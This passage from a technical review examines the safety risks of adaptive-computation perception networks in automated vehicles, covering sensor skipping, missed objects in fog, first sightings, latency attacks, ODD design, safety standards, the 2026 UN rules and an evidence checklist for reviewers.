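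A small floor on layers per sensor also doesn't provide a working backup. Two layers per sensor were close to useless in SWAN's beam-loss test. To keep a usable detector running on each sensor, the floor has to be several layers deep, which leaves little to adapt at small budgets.

### Skipping a sensor removes the cross-check

When the camera shows a pedestrian and the LiDAR shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. A system that has skipped the camera can't detect this disagreement.

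*CLoE* (2026), a method for combining several kinds of medical image, shows how such a check depends on the number of inputs. It scores the reliability of input m by its average agreement with the others:

u_m = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (over the other inputs k) S(p_m, p_k)

Here n is the number of available inputs, p_m is the prediction from input m alone, and S measures how similar two predictions are. If one of three inputs is faulty, it gets a low score because the other two agree with each other. With two inputs, both get the same score if S is symmetric, so a low score indicates a conflict but not which input is faulty. With one input, the formula divides by zero. A car with a camera and a LiDAR has the minimum number of inputs needed to detect a conflict, and it needs radar or some other evidence to resolve it.

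*FUSIONSENSE* labels the images as droppable and keeps the depth maps when either input alone would have given the same output. That is sensible for saving energy, but on these frames a second sensor could have confirmed the first. Dropping an input also counts as "safe" whenever the full network's output stays the same, even if that output misses a pedestrian.

An unsafe skip may go unnoticed while the sensor is off, because the remaining sensor can produce wrong results with high confidence. If several objects appear at once at short range when the skipped sensor returns, that is a sign that skipping it was a mistake.

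Running the full network at regular intervals limits how long such an error can last. The full SWAN system takes 72 ms at a budget of 4, and the full network takes 125 ms. Running the full network on every tenth frame raises the average time by 7%, to about 77 ms, and the amount of arithmetic by about 10%. At 10 frames a second, an error can still last almost a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m.

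Running the full network on a frame also takes longer, so it may miss a deadline that the reduced network meets. The system could deliver the reduced network's result first and then run the full network on the same frame as a check. This raises the average computing time by about 17%, and the check has to share the processor with the next frame. But it allows a direct comparison, since any object that only the full network finds is evidence that computation was reduced too much.

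Montello and colleagues describe a related rule in ROMANUS, a system that can send sensor processing to roadside computers. The system always processes data from at least one sensor inside the vehicle. This protects against a lost connection, but a single local sensor cannot be checked against another.

### A missed object looks like an empty road

Many adaptive systems judge a scene's difficulty from the objects they have already found. If poor data hides an object, the scene looks easier and the system computes less, which makes it less likely to find the object. The routing rule in *Towards Accurate and Efficient 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (EMC2) can illustrate this. The example below is inferred from the published rule, and the paper did not test EMC2 in fog.

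On KITTI, EMC2 treats a candidate as distant if it is more than 23.5 m away. Suppose a parked car is 10 m ahead and a pedestrian is crossing at 40 m.

1. In clear air, the car is near and has high confidence. The pedestrian returns few laser points, so the LiDAR network proposes a distant candidate with low confidence. EMC2 runs its most accurate expert, which uses the camera and takes 526 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin.
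2. Fog now cuts visibility to 150 m. By the formula in *FogDrive*, an echo from the car keeps 67% of its clear-air strength and one from the pedestrian 20%.
3. If the pedestrian's echoes become too weak, the LiDAR network proposes nothing there. The only remaining candidate is the car, which is near and probably still clear.
4. Every remaining candidate is near and confident, so the rule selects the fast expert, which takes 219 ms and uses only LiDAR.

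In the camera image, the pedestrian would still have about 45% of their normal contrast. But EMC2 extracts image features only after its router selects an expert that uses them, so the network never receives the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. Denser fog might also lower the car's confidence, but the rule would then choose the middle expert, which doesn't use the camera either. A frame with no candidates also meets the condition for the fast expert, because no candidate in it is distant or unclear.

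The symptom of an unsafe reduction is that computation falls as the weather gets worse. The distances to the farthest detection and the farthest LiDAR return of any kind should shrink at the same time.

To prevent this, the system could require positive evidence that a scene is easy, because a lack of distant candidates does not show that the road is clear. Laser returns from the road surface, walls or trees beyond 23.5 m do show that the LiDAR can measure that far, so the revised rule would allow the fast expert only if such returns were present in the direction of travel. However, some easy scenes would fail this test, such as an open motorway with little beside it to reflect the pulses, and motorways are where EcoFusion's rule gate saved the most energy. In the worst case, EMC2 would run its most accurate expert on every frame, and its average latency on KITTI would rise from 372.5 to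 526 ms.

Delaying the switch to a smaller network helps with brief errors. The system might wait for five easy frames in a row before switching down, but return to the larger network after a single hard frame. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* includes a run in which detection confidence fluctuated and the output became inconsistent over time. Without a delay, a dip in one object's confidence could make EMC2 change experts from frame to frame. At 10 frames a second, a five-frame delay keeps the larger network running for an extra half second after each hard scene. The delay doesn't help in fog, which can hide the same pedestrian for many frames.

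### Objects seen for the first time

Any system that allocates resources based on past observations has trouble with objects that have just come into view, because it has no record of them. The clearest measurements of this problem come from LiDAR scanning, where the limited resource is laser pulses.

*Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (Shoouri, Tavakoli Taba and Kim, 2025) uses the past four frames to predict where objects will be. The LiDAR then scans those areas densely and the rest sparsely. With CMT as the detector, this cut scanning by about 66% on nuScenes, while mAP fell from 67.9 to 67.5 at low image resolution and rose from 70.3 to 71.0 at high resolution. In tests on whole sequences, only the first four frames used full scans. The paper does not report a separate score for newly appearing objects.

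In *CARE*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) built their own version of history-based scanning and measured its recall on first sightings. They counted 4,148 of these in the nuScenes validation scenes, leaving out objects present at the start. A full scan detected only 24.5% of these objects in their first labelled frame, so the task is hard even without a limit on pulses. With 35% of the pulses, history-based scanning kept 93% of the full scan's recall over all objects but only 70% of its recall on first sightings.

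Their remedy uses the camera to find what the history lacks:

1. A tracker forecasts the positions of known objects, and the system projects them into the image.
2. A 2D detector finds objects in the same image. Any detection that matches a forecast of the same class needs no extra pulses.
3. The system points up to 30% of the pulses towards the remaining detections.
4. Known objects keep the other 70%, so false camera detections cannot take pulses from them. Any unused pulses go to random directions.

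The reserve raised first-sighting recall by 5.2 points with 10% or 20% of the pulses and by 4.3 points with 35%. Recall over all objects fell by 0.8 points with 10% of the pulses and 0.5 points with 20%, but rose by 0.6 points with 35%. In a simulated test with 10% of the pulses, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The car with the reserve detected them at about 15 m and braked in every run. The car with history-based scanning detected them at 11.9 m and braked in three of five runs, although it never hit them.

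Gong and colleagues also found that spreading the reserve evenly over the scene gave worse results than having no reserve, so spare capacity has to go where new objects are likely. A reserve aimed at uncertain areas had the best recall over all objects, but its recall on first sightings was 2 to 3.5 percentage points lower than the camera-guided reserve's, because an object that has returned no points creates no uncertainty. The uncertainty check described above cannot respond to such objects either. Even perfect forecasts of known objects raised first-sighting recall by at most 0.5 percentage points.

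*CARE* also has a rule for reducing the pulses spent on objects that are parked or moving away. The reduction grows with each consecutive frame in which the object looks low-risk and ends at once when it does not. It applies only beyond a guard distance:

d_guard = k · (s₀ + v · T)

where v is the car's speed, s₀ is 2 m, T is 2 s and k is 2. The guard distance is 4 m at a standstill, about 22 m at 16 km/h and 60 m at 50 km/h. Without it, recall on objects within 20 m fell by 1.8 points at the tightest budget. With it, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance at that budget, but at 20% of the pulses it was 3.1 points, so the reductions made sense only when pulses were very scarce.

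During one session with the test vehicle, the camera failed and the system returned to history-based scanning, as designed. This brought back the weakness that the reserve was meant to fix. Newly appearing objects received as few as 1 to 5 cells of the scan, compared with 117 to 123 for objects in areas the system was already covering. Every scanning method missed several close or sideways arrivals.

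These experiments limited the number of laser pulses, not the number of network layers. But a detector that skips regions or drops tokens based on earlier frames would probably have the same weakness. It could use the same remedy if a camera detector that needs little compute ran first.

### Averages hide rare losses

Suppose that 2% of the objects in a test set appear in fog, and a reduced network finds 30 fewer of every 100 of them. If nothing else changes, overall recall drops by 0.6 points. Engineers could easily accept that loss for a 40% saving in time, even though the network has become much worse in fog, where the car most needs it.

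An unchanged average can also hide a loss in one class. On the Lyft driving dataset, Shoouri and colleagues report an mAP of 48.4 with both full and adaptive scans. With adaptive scans, however, the score for motorcycles fell from 31.4 to 23.0, while bicycles rose from 21.1 to 29.3 and pedestrians from 20.5 to 25.2. Motorcycles are rare in that dataset, so some of the drop may be noise, but someone who saw only the average would not know to check.

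The less safe system can get the higher standard score. In Gong and colleagues' tests, *CARE* had a lower NDS than history-based scanning at every budget because most of the scored objects were already being tracked. A designer who chose by NDS would pick history-based scanning, even though it finds fewer new objects.

The safeguard is to set a separate limit on accuracy loss for each condition, distance band and class, and for first sightings, and to fail the design if it exceeds any of them. Checking these limits takes a lot of data. A recall near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points when measured on 100 objects and 1.4 points on 1,000, and more if many of the objects come from the same scene. Comparing both networks on the same objects reduces the error. Training can also improve accuracy. Shoouri and colleagues added a training loss that averages only the worst prediction errors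 on small objects, which raised mAP by 0.2 to 0.5 points and had little effect on the amount of scanning.

### Inputs made to be slow

An attacker can also deliberately slow down a network whose computation depends on its input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) reviews research showing that crafted inputs can make an adaptive network lose most or all of its average saving in computation. The predictions sometimes stay correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy would not detect the attack. Most of these inputs increase the number of items, such as candidate boxes or tokens, that reach a computationally heavy stage.

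Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how slower detection affects a simulated car at a junction with traffic lights. Their camera detector generates its list of objects step by step, with no fixed length, and its time per frame rose from about 0.1 to about 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 m in that time. The slowdown endangered the simulated car and the traffic around it, even though the car predicted how other vehicles would move during the delay.

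Fixed limits are the main defence, and they work best when they cap the number of items entering an expensive stage. Limiting the final list of boxes doesn't help because the computation has already happened. SWAN's layer budget limits computation before it happens, but its token pruning has no fixed limit. A maximum number of tokens would provide one, but on a crowded street it could discard tokens that show real pedestrians.

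Gu and colleagues stress that a slower stage does not always cause a system failure. Whether it does depends on how much spare time the system has, whether delays build up from frame to frame, and what the software does with a late result. The driving experiments they compare do not include a full on-road deployment. Montello and colleagues found no studies that compared the robustness of adaptive and static networks to attack, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. Latency that rises when the traffic has not changed is a useful warning, and logging it takes almost no effort.

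### The computer has to be able to run the full network

The safeguards tend to require extra computation at the same time. In fog, the quality estimate becomes uncertain, distant LiDAR returns disappear and the switching delay keeps the larger network running, so the detector may run near its maximum computation until the fog clears.

A vehicle that relies on these safeguards therefore needs a computer that can run the full network within the deadline. Adaptive computation can still save energy and reduce heat on easy roads, but it does not justify a smaller chip. If engineers choose the chip for the average load, the fallback frames will be late in bad weather.

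A suitable chip can also slow down, for example when it overheats. If it can finish only 12 of SWAN's 20 layers in time, the system cannot return to the full network, however uncertain the quality estimate is. The best available fallback is to run all 12 layers with the gates open, in an allocation that engineers have tested for that condition. Tests can also establish the smallest acceptable budget for each condition. SWAN's results suggest this minimum would be low when only the cameras are damaged and much higher when the LiDAR is. With most LiDAR beams missing, even 16 layers might not be enough. If the computer cannot supply the minimum, changing the allocation will not restore the lost detection range, and the car has to slow down or stop.

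## What the vehicle should do when perception is degraded

When a vehicle's detector finds too little, the vehicle has options besides slowing down or stopping, and its developers have to decide in advance which response each condition calls for.

### The conditions a system is built for

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive and, where the law requires approval, regulators allow it to drive. The draft UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the ODD's area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An ODD might include city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in fog with visibility below 100 m.

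With an adaptive detector, the operational design domain (ODD) must also cover how many layers the computer can run. Suppose engineers tested a car in light fog with 16 layers, but the computer later overheats in the same fog and can run only 6. The weather is still inside the ODD, but nobody has tested the 6-layer detector in it. The ODD should therefore give a minimum layer budget and a maximum speed for each condition. A car whose budget falls below the minimum has left its ODD, just as if it had driven into fog thicker than the ODD allows.

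The car also has to respond early enough. French traffic law, as quoted by DGITM (2022), the transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, gives an automated system three reasons to ask the driver to take over: its state no longer lets it control the vehicle, its conditions of use are no longer met, or it predicts that they will probably stop being met during the manoeuvre. An overheated computer could be an example of the first, and a fog bank ahead is an example of the last. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so it has to respond itself.

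### Responses, from cleaning a lens to suspending service

The vehicle should clean its sensors first, because dirt is a kind of degradation it can remove. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the robotaxi company's account of preparing for winter, describes an automatic system with heating elements that keeps the sensors clear, so the car doesn't need to pull over. Cleaning also helps identify the cause. If the quality estimate recovers afterwards, the problem was dirt; otherwise it is probably weather or a fault. An adaptive detector can hide a dirty lens, because it moves layers to the LiDAR and its detections stay good. The command to clean should therefore depend on each sensor's own quality, not on the combined detections.

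Slowing down is appropriate when weather shortens the detection range. On the wet road used earlier, the safe-speed equation gives 72 km/h for a range of 60 m and 49 km/h for 30 m. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 3.2 seconds and 54 m to slow from 72 to 49 km/h. Until it has slowed, it could not stop in time for an obstacle that appears at the edge of the shorter range, so it should start to slow before it reaches the fog. Waymo's cars share the weather data they gather with the rest of the fleet in the same city, which could warn a following car of fog ahead.

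A lower speed also gives the detector more time. In the 125 ms that SWAN's full network takes on a desktop card, a car covers 2.5 m at 72 km/h and 1.7 m at 49 km/h. A car that slows down in fog therefore has time to run more layers, which it usually needs.

Some manoeuvres need a longer detection range than driving straight ahead. If a turn across oncoming traffic takes five seconds, a car approaching at 50 km/h covers 69 m in that time. A vehicle that can detect cars only 30 m away may drive along the street at 49 km/h, but it cannot tell whether that turn is safe. It can wait for a traffic light that stops the oncoming cars, or choose another route. A fault that affects sensing in only one direction restricts only the manoeuvres that depend on that direction, so a car with a failed rear sensor can keep its lane but should not overtake.

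The next step is to stop, which puts the vehicle in what the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. A Canadian proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation, gives the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of where the vehicle could come to rest. Stopping in the lane is especially dangerous in fog because other drivers cannot see the car. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an association of engineers, would clarify that a vehicle leaving its ODD must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a human on board could take over. Finding one may take a minute or more, and the detector has to work throughout, so the vehicle must decide to stop while it still has enough range and layers to reach the shoulder.

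An operator can also suspend service, but cars already on the road still need a safe way to stop. Fog can degrade perception in every car in a district at once, so the operator should base the decision to suspend on the same ODD table that the cars use. A vehicle need not work through the responses in order. If it loses its LiDAR at speed, it should skip directly to a safe stop.

### What the safety standards require

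ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. (ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed circuit.) Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then work to reduce the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

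This kind of hazard arose with SWAN in real rain and darkness, where every part worked as designed but the gates skipped too many layers. An adaptive network may be safe in a scenario with 16 layers and hazardous in the same scenario with 4, so the analysis has to cover each scenario at each layer budget, along with whatever sets the budget. An overheating chip that slows itself down is also working as designed, so this case seems to fall under ISO 21448 too.

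ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the requirements for each component, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it is safe, and monitoring after release. In SWAN, the controller, the gates and the pruning network can each cause the system to miss a pedestrian, so each needs its own requirements and test data. Checking SWAN's training data against the ODD would have shown, before any testing, that the data contained no rain.

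UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. For an adaptive detector, the main claim might be that computing less never raises the risk of a collision inside the ODD. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the detector meets its deadline and that the gates stay open when the quality estimate is uncertain. The standard also calls for measurements that show when a claim no longer holds on the road. One candidate is the number of objects that only the full network finds.

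The newer ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists the May 2025 text as current. These standards mostly set out what a developer must analyse and document, so the developer still has to choose and justify numerical limits for each condition.

### The UN rules at the end of 2026

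On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two regulations contain the same technical rules, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Under UN Regulation No. 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle and the other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

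Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected it to take effect in January.

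The rules set no numerical limits on performance. Sidley quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The rules also prescribe no technology, so a manufacturer can use an adaptive detector without special permission but must justify it in the safety case.

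According to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, which sells testing software, the scenarios in the safety case must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, sensor or computer failures, and cases in which the vehicle has to start a fallback response. For an adaptive detector, this suggests tests in which the layer budget drops at a bad moment, for example just as a pedestrian steps out in fog.

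Parts of the rules are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document due for adoption in March 2027 and a working group that has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The open questions concern the stopped state, including how to define it and what the system must do afterwards. According to a British paper, some requirements also have no matching method of assessment.

National rules differ:

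- The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, give guidance on testing and on the ODD.
- China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. As GlobalAutoRegs reports, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a human driver who is supposed to take over fails to do so, the vehicle must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.
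- The United States has no federal regulation of this kind, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, explains that each country decides how far to adopt the UN text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not write it into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

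### What operators do

Waymo combines cameras, radar and LiDAR. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and when it detects low traction, the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, tests on closed courses for events such as losing grip on ice, and uses simulation for rare weather. It then sets guidelines for when its cars may operate in local conditions. These measures cover most of the responses above, but the description is Waymo's own. It includes no visibility or traction limits and no detection results, so outsiders cannot check what limits Waymo uses.

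Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, and the company limits their hours. On 3 October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that service in Austin would end at 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Tangermann (2026) quotes Musk's reason for not running later in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk also argues cameras can see very well in the dark with the right processing.

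A closing time is easy to enforce but only loosely related to visibility. Tangermann notes that the sun was setting in Austin just after 7 p.m., so the cars already drove for almost three hours in the dark before the change. The road is also no darker at 11 than at 10. An ODD based on measured light and contrast would match the stated problem better. The image may still contain faint information about a grey animal on dark tarmac, so a system that cut camera layers at night could make the problem worse.

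NHTSA is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility. The cars have used Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek, describes nine crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust degraded the cameras. One crash was fatal and another caused an injury. The investigation has reached the engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, including one about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation was still open in October, according to Potter.

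Nine crashes are not enough to estimate the system's risk without knowing the distance driven in such conditions. But NHTSA's requests show what a regulator may examine after a crash. One topic is a 2024 change that turned the system's degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. NHTSA is therefore examining how the vehicle responded to poor sensor data as well as what the cameras could detect. With an adaptive detector, a regulator could also examine the decision to compute less.

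No operator publicly discloses using adaptive computation of this kind. Waymo's account does not cover how much computation its networks do on each frame, and neither do the reports on Tesla's service and the investigation. Either company might still use the technique, but the public evidence comes from research, mostly on recorded data and in simulation.

### Evidence to ask for before accepting an adaptive detector

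A reviewer could be a regulator, an independent assessor or a manufacturer buying a detector from a supplier. The numbers in this table are suggestions, because the rules above don't specify any of them. The developer should fix each limit before running the test.

| Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| ODD table | Every condition has a minimum layer budget and a maximum speed. |
| Recall of the full and reduced networks on the same frames, by condition, distance and class, and for first sightings | The loss stays below its limit in every group, even at the upper end of the margin of error. |
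| Damage to both sensors at once, damage types left out of training, and real recordings from each condition in the ODD | The same limits hold, or the system stops skipping layers by itself. |
| Detection range at each layer budget | The car can stop within that range at the maximum speed in the ODD table, using its slowest measured reaction time. |
| Latency of the slowest permitted configuration on the vehicle's own computer, hot, in its lowest power mode and with the other software running | None of 30,000 frames misses the deadline. |
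| A compiled fixed network with the same latency, trained on the same data | The adaptive network finds more objects in the conditions it is meant for, by more than the difference between training runs. |
| Wrong quality estimates, such as "clear" in fog, that testers insert on purpose | Within a second, the system runs its full budget or the car begins to slow down. |
| Simulated drives in which boxes arrive after their measured delay | Collisions and near misses are no more frequent than with the full network in the same scenarios. |
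| Fallback drives with a dirty lens, a fog bank, a failed LiDAR and an overheated computer | All 60 drives end in a permitted place, and the detector never falls below its minimum budget. |
| Log of which computation ran on each frame | Rerunning 1,000 randomly chosen frames with the logged layers and tokens gives the same boxes, within a small tolerance. |
| Monitoring after launch | The system stops reducing computation if the full network finds more extra objects than it did in testing. |
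| Record of changes | After any change to the weights, compiler or computer, the developer repeats the affected tests. |

Two of these numbers come from a rule of thumb in statistics. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Testing 30,000 frames with none late therefore supports a rate below 1 in 10,000, but only if the frames come from many different drives, because neighbouring frames are alike. Sixty successful stops support only a rate below 5%, and a 5% failure rate would be far too high for a public service. The stops check the real vehicle, but the developer would also need thousands of simulated stops.

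The comparison with a fixed network may be the hardest test for an adaptive network to pass. In SWAN's results with blurred cameras, the controller's advantage over an even split almost disappeared at budgets of 8 layers or more. If a compiled fixed network does equally well, the reviewer should prefer it because it has no gates that can fail and needs far fewer tests.

The log should record, for every frame:

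- the time, the layer budget and the reason for that budget, such as the power mode or the load on the graphics processor,
- the quality estimate for each sensor,
- the layers that the controller chose and the layers that ran after the gates,
- the tokens that the network kept, as a count and a fingerprint of the selection,
- the latency.

For a network with 20 layers, about 64 bytes would hold all of this. At 10 frames a second that is 2.3 MB an hour, much less than one second of camera images. The reason for the budget matters because it depends on the state of the computer, which an investigator cannot recreate from the sensor data. If the controller ran again on a cool computer in a laboratory, it might choose more layers and find a pedestrian that the car missed. Japan has raised a similar concern about driving systems that consist of one large AI model. An update summarised by GlobalAutoRegs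 records broad agreement that tracing the root cause of a failure is important.

The data recorder that the UN rules require would not be enough. Recommendations for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include exits from the ODD, fallback responses and, around events such as collisions, vehicle dynamics and sensor information, but not which layers a network ran. A correction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) makes images mandatory from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after it. But fog can thicken over ten minutes, and a gate may skip camera layers throughout, so the computation log has to run continuously. Investigators also need to be able to read it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft requirements for the recorder already call for an electronic interface that follows a public standard, and the log could use the same one.

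After launch, reviewers can compare the log with near misses, which are much more common than crashes. A European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested two simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. If short gaps are more common on frames processed with few layers than on those processed with many, in the same weather and at similar speeds, the operator should raise the minimum budget for that weather.
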